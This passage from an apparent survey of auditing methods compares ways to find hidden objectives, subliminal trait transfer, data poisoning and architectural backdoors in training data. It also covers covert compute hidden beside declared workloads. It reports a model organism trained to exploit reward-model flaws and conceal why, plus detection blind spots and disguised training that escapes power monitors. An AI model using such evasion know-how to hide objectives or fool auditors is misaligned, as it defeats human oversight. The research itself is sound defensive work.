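The law holds when every hidden bit causes some detectable distortion and the observer knows well enough what covers look like. A perfectly secure method causes no distortion, so c is zero and the limit disappears, which is why a declared language model could hide a fixed number of bits per token however long the file was. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* therefore goes too far in describing the law as valid for every method of hiding and detection. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because the proofs rest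 on fairly restrictive assumptions and some other models allow the message to grow in proportion to n.

How much a sender can hide also depends on what the sender is assumed to be able to do. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) describes a case where the sender can safely alter only about √n symbols but can hide about √n × log n bits, because the choice of which symbols to alter also carries information. It adds that the square-root limit may not apply at all to a sender who can write to the cover material rather than only add noise to it. The developer of a training file can certainly write to that file.

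For an auditor worried about steering, the total push on the model matters more than the length of a hidden message. In the log-linear account of data selection, a small push in the same direction from each of n examples adds up in proportion to n, while random variation grows as √n. An auditor who could measure each example's push in that direction would therefore notice any total well above the random variation between files with no hidden objective. A total too small to notice would move the model about as far as chance might. But the push depends on the model as well as the text, so an auditor who has only the text can't measure it directly.

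### A detection guarantee for some backdoors

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for detecting one type of poisoning. In their example, an attacker adds a small magenta square to some pictures in a training set and labels them "airliner", so that the trained model will mistake any military jet with a magenta square for an airliner. Their Conformal Separability Test needs trusted clean data. The auditor trains one model on it and another on the suspect data, then compares what is plausible under each model.

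The definition of plausibility used here comes from a technique called conformal prediction. For a given picture and a possible label, the auditor uses the model to score how unusual the combination is. The p-value of the label is the share of examples that are at least as unusual. A label is plausible at threshold ε if its p-value is above ε. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the true label of a new picture is plausible with probability at least 1 − ε.

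For each picture x, the test calculates

max over labels y of min(p-value of y in the clean model, p-value of y in the suspect model)

The auditor flags the picture if the result is at most ε, which means that no label is plausible under both models. For a jet with a magenta square, the only plausible label might be "fighter" under the clean model and "airliner" under the suspect model. If two datasets are honest and independent, the auditor flags a picture with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% for ε = 0.05.

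By the theorem, an effective attack always produces such a disagreement, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Much of the theorem's strength comes from its definition of "effective". An attack counts as effective on a picture if the attacker's label is the suspect model's only plausible label and is implausible under the clean model, so the two models have no plausible label in common. The definition is still reasonable, since an attack that fails to meet it has not changed the model's answer with much confidence. The bound on false alarms is harder to apply because it assumes independent datasets, while in the experiments the suspect data was a poisoned copy of the clean data.

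Measured error rates were well below the bound when the attacker poisoned enough of the training pictures. Esfandiari and colleagues tested 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures that neither model had trained on. With 1% of the training pictures poisoned and ε = 0.05, the test missed 1.4% of the triggered pictures in CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean ones. On a set of German traffic signs, it missed 1.7% of the triggered pictures and flagged no clean ones. With only 0.01% poisoned, the attack on the traffic signs still worked 88% of the time, and the test missed 27.5% of the triggered pictures.

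They also tried a gradient-matching attack, which leaves the chosen picture itself unaltered. The attack succeeded 35% of the time across 100 pairs of models. The test missed 9% and had a false alarm rate of 3%.

The test's running time grows only polynomially, whereas an earlier method with a guarantee could take exponential time. But the auditor has to train two models and obtain clean data, and Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how little clean data would be enough. The guarantee covers classification with a fixed list of labels and triggers that the attacker adds to existing examples. It doesn't cover attacks that add genuine, correctly labelled examples to create a misleading pattern, so it excludes the kind of selection that worked on language models. It also doesn't cover tampering with the loss function.

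The test would be more useful for data whose labels are hard to verify, such as medical scans, than for the arithmetic file, where the auditor can check the sums. Even for scans, a false alarm rate of 1.6% would mean 16,000 wrong flags in a million honest examples.

### Reading the file

A careful reader can spot some kinds of poisoned data without a reference set, including harmful instructions, insecure code, wrong answers and runs of random tokens. But large datasets take too long to read. A million exercises at a hundred tokens each come to about 75 million words, which would take one person some 5,000 hours at 250 words a minute, or two and a half working years. The reader's attention would fail long before then. Esfandiari and colleagues think an engineer who inspected a large, irregular set of images would probably miss a small manipulation, though they know of no study that has measured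 this.

A language model can read the whole file and apply the same instructions to every document. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that a language-model judge combined with a check for unusual word frequencies stopped standard poisoning attacks. Both checks are inexpensive, and an audit without them would miss the easiest cases. Like any other detector, though, they can raise many false alarms in a large file. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents will flag 10,000 in a million.

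Readers and statistical tests tend to catch different things. In their work on detection, Bai and colleagues show texts with hidden messages that several trained classifiers confidently misjudged, even though a person would find the texts unreadable or irrational. They argue that as hiding methods bring a text's statistics closer to those of human writing, the text makes less sense. Large language models weaken this trade-off because their ordinary output is both fluent and varied.

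Steering is harder to spot in the data than a crude backdoor because the examples may contain nothing objectionable. The Phantom Transfer attack survived all eleven data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tested. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) reports training data that passed a safety screen and still made a model misaligned. In both cases, an auditor who relied on these checks alone would have let the training go ahead.

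## Testing the data with the model that will learn from it

A model may respond to a signal in its training file that was missed by filters that read only the text. An auditor with a copy of the model can therefore look for the signal in the model's response to the file.

A screen run before training can check data for a hidden objective without a full training run, by measuring how the starting model responds to the data. The best screens would also identify the trait the data would teach.

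### Recovering the teacher's instructions

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, September 2026) introduced SALVE, a method that searches for a system prompt that would explain the data. If an auditor of the owl experiment could try every possible instruction on the original model, the instruction that made the number lists most probable should be the one the teacher was given.

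Write x for a request, y for the teacher's reply and s* for the teacher's hidden prompt. With a candidate prompt s, the original model's average loss on the data is

L(s) = average of −ln p(y | x, s) = H + D(s*‖s)

H is the entropy of the teacher's replies, which doesn't depend on the candidate. D is the relative entropy between the replies the model would give under the two prompts, the same quantity that Cachin used to define secure steganography. D is never negative and is zero when s = s*, so no candidate can do better than the true prompt. Hu and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on how the model's weights came about, no other prompt does equally well.

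The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data from a teacher that has the same weights as the auditor's model and samples its replies at their natural probabilities. Real datasets break some of these conditions. The proof also doesn't establish how much worse the second-best prompt is, so "You love owls" and "You adore owls" might be very hard to tell apart.

Nobody can try every prompt, so SALVE approximates the search in three steps:

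1. It puts 128 adjustable lists of numbers where the tokens of a system prompt would go. Gradient descent tunes this "soft prompt" until the model predicts the suspect data as well as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The soft prompt isn't text, but the model can often put its content into words.
3. It builds the answer sentence by sentence. In each round it tries 16 continuations of each of the four best partial prompts, and keeps the four that give the lowest loss on 256 training examples.

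The test data came from four Qwen2.5-7B teachers that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Each wrote 10,000 lists of numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". A run took about an hour and a half on one high-end chip.

Seven other methods of searching for a prompt were run 20 times each and never named the animal. One asked GPT-5.4-mini to keep improving its proposals, and got readable but generic prompts. Several used gradients to choose tokens, which lowered the loss but produced gibberish. However, an earlier method called LARGO, which also puts a soft prompt into words, named the animal in 17 of 20 runs. Sampling many complete answers and keeping the best one named it in 18. The sentence-by-sentence search therefore added little here. Success seems to depend on a model's ability to describe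 a soft prompt, which Hu and colleagues say is not well understood.

The measured losses also show that such lists are easy to detect with the right model. The average loss was 0.516 with Qwen's standard system prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's. By the equation above, the difference is roughly the relative entropy between ordinary replies and the teacher's, about 0.15 bits per token, which is 150 times the leak per toss of the biased coin. An auditor who compared the file with fresh lists from the unprompted model should soon notice a difference, but would not learn that it had anything to do with cats.

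### A trait in the data that the student does not learn

Two Llama models barely changed after training on their teachers' lists, but the prompts SALVE recovered from those lists also named the animal. The Llama students did acquire the preference when Hu and colleagues changed the training, either by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt or by training only the table that turns tokens into numbers.

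An alarm from SALVE therefore does not predict what a particular run will do, and a developer could fairly object that the declared script would not pass the trait to the student. But the same data might have an effect under a different script, so an auditor should approve the data and the script together. Recovery tracked the effect more closely when the researchers diluted the data with unrelated lists. The prompts began to name the animal at about the same mixture where the student's preference began to rise.

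The method also works on some data that no biased teacher wrote. Following Aden-Ali and colleagues, the researchers used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to select 25,000 genuine preference pairs from a pool of 740,000, with the aim of making a model trained on them flattering or malicious. They then ran SALVE three times on each of five models, four of which had played no part in the selection. Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt and guessed five ways training might change the model, and a separate judge checked the guesses. At least one guess was right 62% of the time for flattery and 74% for malice. On randomly chosen pairs, the guesses were almost never right.

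This is one of the few published tests that can expose a hidden effect created by selection alone, but it is noisy. Four of the 15 prompts recovered from the flattery data led to no correct guesses, so an auditor would need several runs. One successful prompt included both a promise to give only compliments and a warning that its author was "very judgmental about carbs". The judge in the experiment knew which trait to look for, but an auditor would have to decide which of the two was worrying. There were also only 15 control prompts. A test that wrongly flagged one honest file in six would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of them.

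### What a clean result from SALVE leaves open

One prompt can describe only the most noticeable things about a dataset. The prompt that best explained the arithmetic file might just be a request for clear, step-by-step solutions, even if the data also leaned slightly towards flattery.

Rare triggers are an even harder case. Suppose 250 documents in a million contain a backdoor. SALVE scores its candidates on a sample of 256 training examples, which would have only about a 6% chance of including any of those documents. So even a prompt that described the backdoor perfectly would usually score no better than one that left it out.

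The method is also weak when the teacher's bias did not come from a prompt. When a steering vector biased the teacher, only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36 runs, such a prompt was among the candidates, but the search returned one with a lower loss. Hu and colleagues suggest that words are sometimes a poor way to express what a model would learn from the data.

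The auditor also needs the right starting weights. In another experiment, a model first learned a cipher from harmless examples and then trained on harmful examples written in that cipher. When SALVE started from the cipher-trained model, for every cipher and model tested, at least one run in four produced a prompt that mentioned or requested something harmful. When it started from the original model, it returned generic prompts in all but one case. An auditor who used the original model instead would probably have approved the file.

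### Comparing the student's first step with the teacher's change

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tries to predict how strongly a trait will transfer. Let Δ be the change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and d₀ the direction of the student's first training step on the teacher's data. Madl defines

coverage = (d₀ · Δ) / (‖d₀‖ × ‖Δ‖)

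This is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the earlier model with two weights, a and b, the teacher raised only b. On number prompts whose output is a + 0.01b, the student's first step is almost entirely in a, and coverage is about 0.01. If we add equally many prompts whose output is a − 0.01b, the changes to a cancel, leaving a step entirely in b, so coverage is 1. The step is now tiny, but coverage measures only its direction. With both sets of prompts, unlike with the first alone, the student eventually acquires the whole preference.

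An auditor needs the teacher's weights to calculate coverage, and a developer who buys data from an outside supplier may not have them. The screen also doesn't work for the original owl experiment, because its teacher was prompted. A prompted teacher has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero and coverage is undefined.

Madl tested coverage with the small digit classifier of Cloud and colleagues, whose student trains only on random noise. Across 54 kinds of noise, the rank correlation between coverage and the student's accuracy at recognising digits was about 0.95. The size of the first step was not a useful predictor, with a correlation of −0.36.

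Madl also predicted student accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, and the predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Madl had expected one kind, which contained only fine detail, to transfer little, but the accuracy predicted from coverage was 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%. Changing the noise to raise coverage also raised accuracy, which is evidence that the correlation is not a coincidence.

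### Preferences that pass through the vocabulary

Coverage did much worse in language models. Madl fine-tuned teachers to favour one word, such as "seven", and trained students to match the teachers' full next-token probabilities. The loss excluded the favoured word, so nothing directly trained the student to use it. Its average probability on new prompts still rose from less than 0.01% to 51% in a Pythia model and 62% in a Qwen model.

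The effect depended on the table that turns a model's internal activity into a score for each token. Words such as "six" and "eight" have rows in this table similar to the row for "seven". The teacher also raised the probabilities of these words, and a student that learned to do the same raised the probability of "seven" too. When Madl edited the row for "seven" to remove the overlap, the word's probability fell below 0.1%, while the model's general performance on text was unchanged. An auditor could not have prevented the preference just by deleting a forbidden word from the training targets.

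This channel does not require shared starting weights. Different models trained on similar text end up with similar overlaps between words. In one comparison, a student built from a separately trained version of Pythia had a coverage of 0.07, compared with 0.29 for a student with the teacher's own starting weights, yet the preference transferred slightly more strongly to the first student. An auditor who treated low coverage as a sign of safety would have approved the run with the stronger transfer.

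These students had much more information than a text file contains, because they received the teacher's probabilities for all the other tokens. Madl found that the same channel also operated when students trained on number lists written by a teacher, but the favoured digit's probability rose only to about 2%. Other mechanisms, such as the divergence tokens, may well matter more when students train on such lists.

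### Predictive, mechanistic and deployable screens

Madl distinguishes three senses in which a screen can be valid:

- A predictive screen has scores that correlate with how strongly traits transfer.
- A mechanistic screen measures something that the transfer depends on, so changing that quantity changes the transfer.
- A deployable screen has a fixed threshold with a known miss rate, even for an unknown trait in a different model.

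In the digit network, coverage predicted transfer and was part of the mechanism behind it. In Pythia, it only predicted transfer. Across 50 randomly sampled words, a word that transferred strongly had a higher coverage score than one that didn't 94% of the time, but swapping the starting weights changed the score without weakening the transfer. In Qwen, coverage did not predict transfer. The corresponding figure was 49%, no better than chance, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless cases missed 70% of the strong transfers.

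The distinction matters because a developer who is trying to pass the test may be able to lower a score that only correlates with the effect, without removing the effect itself.

Testing only a few convenient examples can also make a screen look better than it is. Madl tried a second score, based on how closely a word's row overlaps with its neighbours. In six hand-picked pairs of words in Qwen, the word with the higher score always transferred more strongly. The correlation disappeared across 50 words chosen without regard to the score. None of the pre-training screens Madl tested was deployable in a real language model.

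SALVE isn't deployable in this sense either, because it has no threshold with a known miss rate and can find a trait that the declared run would not pass on. Its advantage is that it returns a description, which an auditor can use to decide what to test in the trained model.

### Sycophancy that the audits could not pin down

Flattery is closer to the worry about the arithmetic file than a favourite word. Madl trained a teacher based on Gemma-3-1B to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true, and trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for replies to other claims. Words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" did not count towards the loss. To separate sycophancy from a general habit of saying yes, Madl measured

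transfer = change in agreement with false claims − change in agreement with true claims

The student acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. Masking words similar to the removed ones hardly reduced this effect, and it remained when Madl replaced the student's output table with the original model's. The behaviour was therefore mostly in the rest of the network, where one might expect coverage to work. But coverage, though slightly above zero, hardly varied between datasets, so there was no usable threshold.

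Madl reports that sycophancy evaded four audits, but the evidence for them is uneven. One was the pre-training screen. The second, a scan of the finished student, raised an alarm but found no word whose removal would stop the sycophancy. The third, an active search for hidden behaviour, failed, but Madl ran it on a different model, which had a secret trigger. The fourth was a general repair that needs no knowledge of the trait. Madl tested it on a model's preference for certain words, and it ruined the model before it removed the preference. The repair also changes only the output table, which the sycophancy largely bypasses.

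A direct test would have caught the sycophancy, since Madl measured it by presenting the student with false claims. The audits failed to reveal it to someone who didn't already know what to look for. Unlike a file of sums, the data also had prompts containing users' claims, so a reader would have had some reason to test for sycophancy.

### Gradients and steering vectors

Hadley and Gultepe looked for a trait in the gradients that the data produces before any training. For each dataset they calculated

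g = average of ∇ₕ loss

where h is the model's internal activity at one layer. The result shows how the loss on the data would change if that activity shifted slightly. They compared g with the steering vectors for a set of animals. In Gemma, the gradient from each steered teacher's number lists correlated with the vector for that teacher's animal. Adding the gradient direction to the model's activity even made the model name the animal somewhat more often. The activity itself, measured while the model read the lists, showed no such pattern.

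The correlation was weaker in Llama, and steering Llama with the gradient had no coherent effect. With prompted teachers, neither model's gradients revealed anything about the animal. SALVE, by contrast, works well on prompted teachers but poorly on steered ones. An auditor with the starting weights could use both methods.

The gradient test also requires a list of traits to check for. Hadley and Gultepe say they would probably not have identified the hidden signals without knowing the animals' vectors in advance. An auditor could prepare vectors for flattery, deception and a few hundred other traits, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm, and the list might still omit the trait hidden in the data.

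### Examining the finished model

After training, an auditor can compare the model with its earlier version. Hadley and Gultepe found that when the teacher model had been steered, the average change in the student's internal activity favoured words such as "Cats" and "owl", which revealed the trait. When the teacher had been prompted instead, the favoured words were mostly unrelated to the animal.

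An auditor can also compare the finished model with students trained on clean data. Madl used 30 such students to measure how much a word's probability tends to rise by chance, then looked for words whose probability had risen more. This scan separated students with a favourite word from clean ones almost perfectly, even when the word's probability was only a few hundredths of a percent. It resembles the earlier test for flattery with 99 honest training runs, but the auditor doesn't have to name the trait first, because the scan covers the whole vocabulary. It still requires many training runs, and it works better for word preferences than for general behaviour.

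The best-known practice run of a full audit is a game described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the AI models that rate responses during training, regardless of what the user wanted. They first trained it on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and conceal why it did so. The model also exploited the other five. This is better evidence of an objective than anything in the number-list experiments, because the 52 behaviours had only the pursuit of a high score in common.

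Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. All four had some access to the model, though to differing degrees, and three could also study a representative sample of the training data. Partway through, each team learned one of the model's odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. The three teams with data succeeded and the fourth failed.

The breakthrough was finding the few documents about flawed judges, because a team could then read off the list of flaws or ask the model about them. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and looked for features linked to worrying AI behaviour. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search by meaning worked just as well for finding the same documents. The autoencoder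 worked better when the search started from a strange recipe. Searching the data for similar text found only more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about flawed judges.

The arithmetic file contains no document that explains its hidden purpose, so access to the data would help much less in that case. The game also had only four teams, and their access to the model differed, so its results can't show how much of the fourth team's failure was due to the missing data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

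### Later audits

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They trained it harder against confessing, and two questioning techniques that had sometimes worked on the original almost never worked on the new version. An existing sparse autoencoder still had a feature that became active when the model exploited one of the flaws. On ordinary text, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology. The researchers did not run a new auditing game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's importance.

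In February, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) published a larger test, *AuditBench*, for which they built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including deference to users and secret political loyalties. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model without seeing its training data and submitted ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or altered the suspect model's internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall. One of these, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored or misread.

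Results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviours. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the models had trained on documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less when they had trained on examples of the behaviour, and the benefit largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. Worked arithmetic solutions are examples of behaviour, so the harder case applies to them.

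The choice of test scenarios also mattered. The investigator found excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs using conversation alone, but in 41 of 64 when it could also read transcripts from a separate automated tester. The same transcripts made it worse at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare. Much stronger investigators than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available, so these rates probably understate how well a current auditor could do against the same models. Stronger suspect models might also be better at concealment.

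Developers' own safety assessments now cover some of the same topics. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on training data monitoring and on the model's ability to keep secrets.

The table compares the tests by what they require and where they are known to fail.

| Test | Access needed | Hidden effect covered | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE (Hu and colleagues) | Data, training loss and starting weights | Traits that a short instruction could produce, including some created by selecting data | Most steered teachers; probably rare triggers and faint secondary traits |
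| Data gradients (Hadley and Gultepe) | Data, starting weights and a list of candidate directions | Preferences from steered teachers | Prompted teachers, and traits missing from the list |
| Coverage (Madl) | Data, starting weights and the teacher's weights | Transfer in a small digit network | Word preferences that pass through the vocabulary; too weak to flag sycophancy |
| Vocabulary scan (Madl) | Finished model and many students trained on clean data | Preferences for single words | Conditional behaviour, which may raise an alarm but leaves no word to identify it |
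| Data search combined with questioning (Anthropic) | Finished model and a sample of its training data | An objective that some training documents describe | Data that never mentions the objective |
| AI investigator (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Conversation with the finished model, plus optional tools | Behaviour that shows up in varied conversations | Models trained on examples and then trained not to confess |

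## Another computation inside a declared workload

The arithmetic model and its data could pass every test while the chips were also training a second, separate model. The approved script might contain code for this hidden training, which an auditor could find by studying the script closely enough. Or the script might do only what it appears to do, while undeclared code runs beside it on the same chips. Reading the script would not reveal that code, so the auditor would need evidence from the hardware.

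### What an auditor can learn from the code

No general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do on every input, but training scripts are more predictable than most programs. Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors require a fixed form with the structure of gradient descent:

g = gradient of the loss on the current batch, at the current weights

new weights = old weights + u(g and earlier gradients)

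Here u is the update rule, which must be simple, for instance short enough to write in 10,000 characters of Python. The auditor runs each function separately, so that each function can use only its listed inputs. The auditor can also swap in a trusted function to calculate the gradient. A script in this form can't directly copy finished weights out of the data file. The auditor can then focus on the function that turns a batch into a loss, where the developer has the most freedom left.

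The auditor also has an advantage over someone looking for backdoors in ordinary software, because the inputs to the declared run are known. It doesn't matter how the script would behave on other inputs. Replaying part of the run shows what the code does with the declared data.

Extra work inside the script is harder to judge. Calculations that never affect the arithmetic model's weights could be leftovers that an engineer forgot to delete, padding that makes the run look larger than it is, or a second training run. A compiler or a language model that reads code can search for unused calculations, but Baker and colleagues consider this the most challenging of the methods they list for catching inflated claims about computing. A developer training a second model would also have to save it somewhere, so it makes sense to check everything the script writes to disk or sends over a network.

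Even a complete reading of the code can establish at most that the weights change only through gradients of the declared loss on the declared data. That was also true in the subliminal learning experiments, where nothing was wrong with the code.

### Proving that users' inputs stay apart

Code can also contain a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced backdoors hidden in a model's architecture (the sequence of operations it performs) rather than in its data. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to an architecture can let one user read or alter another user's answers when a server processes their requests in the same batch.

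Their defence is a form of information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data can go. Before anyone uses the model, a checker gives each user in the batch a number. It then works through the model's operations and labels every value with the lowest and highest user numbers that could have influenced it. Combining two values from user 3 gives the labels (3, 3). Combining values from users 3 and 7 gives (3, 7), and no later operation can make the two labels equal again. The model passes if both labels on each user's output are that user's number. This proves non-interference, meaning that no user's input can affect another user's output.

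Such a proof is possible because a model's operations follow a fixed plan, with few of the branches and loops that make ordinary programs hard to analyse. Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. The leaks seem unintended. They came from a common way of saving memory, which rounds numbers to a scale set by the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, so one user's extreme value makes the rounding coarser for everyone else. The checker reached neither result for the other 1,050 files. It needs fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation a model uses, and some models don't meet those conditions.

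A pass covers only the input sizes that the checker examined. It is also reliable only if nobody has tampered with the compiler, which translates the model into instructions for the chip. Earlier researchers had shown that a tampered compiler can add a backdoor to a clean model.

For an auditor of training data, the more important limit is that the checker treats the model's weights as neutral constants, regardless of where they came from. If the arithmetic file has taught the model to flatter, the model can flatter every user in the batch without mixing their inputs and still pass the check. The auditor couldn't require the training run to keep examples separate in the same way, because training is supposed to let every example influence the same weights. A similar analysis might instead prove that the weights depend only on the declared files. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show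 what those files taught the model.

### Accounting for the chips' time

To check for undeclared code running beside the script, the auditor can use compute accounting, which compares the work the developer declared with the work the chips could have done.

Suppose the developer used eight Nvidia A100 chips for one hour. At the usual 16-bit precision, an A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, so the capacity is

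8 × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ = 9.0 × 10¹⁸ operations

For a model with 7 billion weights, the arithmetic run takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 47% of the capacity. The remaining 53% would be enough for a second run of the same size.

An honest developer could easily have such a gap. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and utilisation, the share of peak capacity that goes into the declared work, is commonly around 50% in training runs. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the engineering quality.

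One of their methods is to assume that the developer worked efficiently. If the auditor believes that a good engineer could reach 60% on this task, the declared run accounts for

4.2 × 10¹⁸ / (1.12 × 10¹⁸ per chip-hour × 0.6) = 6.2 chip-hours

out of eight, so 1.8 chip-hours are unexplained. An honest but less skilled developer would have no explanation for them. If the auditor accepts 47% as the best possible figure, the whole hour is explained, but it would also be explained if the developer had reached 60% and used the spare time for something else.

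The unexplained time hardly matters in a single hour on eight chips. With the same proportions on 10,000 chips over 90 days, it would be enough to train the 13-billion-parameter model from Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments more than 150 times.

Recomputation adds to the uncertainty. Chips often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that requires 10²⁵ operations in theory, but for which the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor who allows for recomputation has to know that it took place, because the allowance could otherwise hide other work.

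### What a power meter adds

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable should give some idea of how many operations took place. It also doesn't depend on software that the developer controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much this helps. The total energy is

E = (declared operations × energy for each) + (hidden operations × energy for each) + overhead

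and the meter shows only E. The energy per operation varies with the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage. On one A100, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The overhead, which is what the chip draws without doing any declared work, could vary by 41 watts. An auditor has to allow for the most energy an honest run might have used, so

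hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about declared work + uncertainty about overhead) / energy per hidden operation

where both uncertainties are in joules. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

The table gives the result as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The middle column shows the worst case over all possible levels of declared work. The last column applies the formula to the arithmetic run, assuming the eight chips are identical to the one the researchers measured.

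| What the auditor knows | Worst case | Arithmetic run |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| Also the energy the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Also that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Also that the chip never sat cold and idle | 0.059 | 0.049 |

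Values above 1 are possible because hidden work could use a faster, less precise number format. For the arithmetic run, the 1.07 in the first row comes from using the free 53% of the hour at double speed. In that case, the auditor could have ruled out just as much with a clock as with the meter. If every condition in the table is met, the largest possible hidden computation falls to about a tenth of the declared run.

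The worst case assumes that all the uncertainties favour the developer at once, which may not be possible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of honest and dishonest workloads that used the same total energy. The dishonest ones hid work equal to up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for an auditor with only the meter and the number format is between 0.41 and 1.16.

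The lower rows are less certain than the first. Re-running the declared work helps only if the auditor knows the chip's clock speed, because the energy per operation depends on it, and no method of checking clock speed is ready for use. If the auditor doesn't know it, the limit stays near 1. The third row depends on an assumption about what a cheat would want to compute. The figures also come from only one type of chip, measured by its own energy counter rather than an external meter.

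### Telling training from other work

An auditor can also ask what kind of work the chips were doing. This is most useful when the developer has declared only inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. Their classifier recognised training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put the auditor's own current probe on the power supply of a single chip and recorded 1,610 traces from 17 open-weight models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier using these traces was 97% accurate on families of models it had not seen. Against some disguised training, detection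 fell to 43% in the first study and 48% in the second, although a further test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate to at least 98%.

A treaty partner may not accept a probe on every chip. A power meter on a whole building or row of machines would be less intrusive, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether it would be enough to detect training. About once a second in large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, which gives the building's power use a rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes.

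When nobody tried to hide the training, the method detected it in at least 96% of five-minute windows, and it gave a false alarm in 1% of windows where the workload was as declared. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false alarm rate per window would mean about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the windows into one verdict. Their test works like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets in each window that the developer is dishonest. A result that only 1% of honest windows would match or exceed multiplies the stake by five, while an ordinary result shrinks it. The alarm goes off if the stake reaches £1,000. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to gain if the developer is honest, so an honest developer has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever triggering the alarm. In 2,000 simulated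 honest days, it went off three times.

The best-hidden training escaped notice in 73% of single windows, but only about one such run in seven was still undetected after a day. Nearly all of those would have escaped the same test however long it continued. In trials with a small language model of 30 million parameters, hidden training needed 93% more compute than honest training to reach the same loss, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings for both. A state with plenty of chips might accept the extra compute, but nobody has measured how much a large model would need.

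All the power traces in this study were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they built the model of inference themselves and had no real traces to check it against. Legitimate work, such as a large batch of evaluations, can also produce a regular power pattern. The method searches only for training that synchronizes its chips and repeats its steps at a rate within a set range.

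### Comparing the chip with its own record

An auditor could learn what the permitted work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and investigate anything else. Scher and Thiergart proposed this in their 2025 report. Inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips are doing approved work, and record how much power the chips use. After that, they only need to monitor power use, unless the readings depart from the record.

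*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea on one Nvidia H200. A coil around the chip's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a 168-million-parameter model. The monitor learned only from the declared work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle), but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In tests on a separate day, it detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds of the start.

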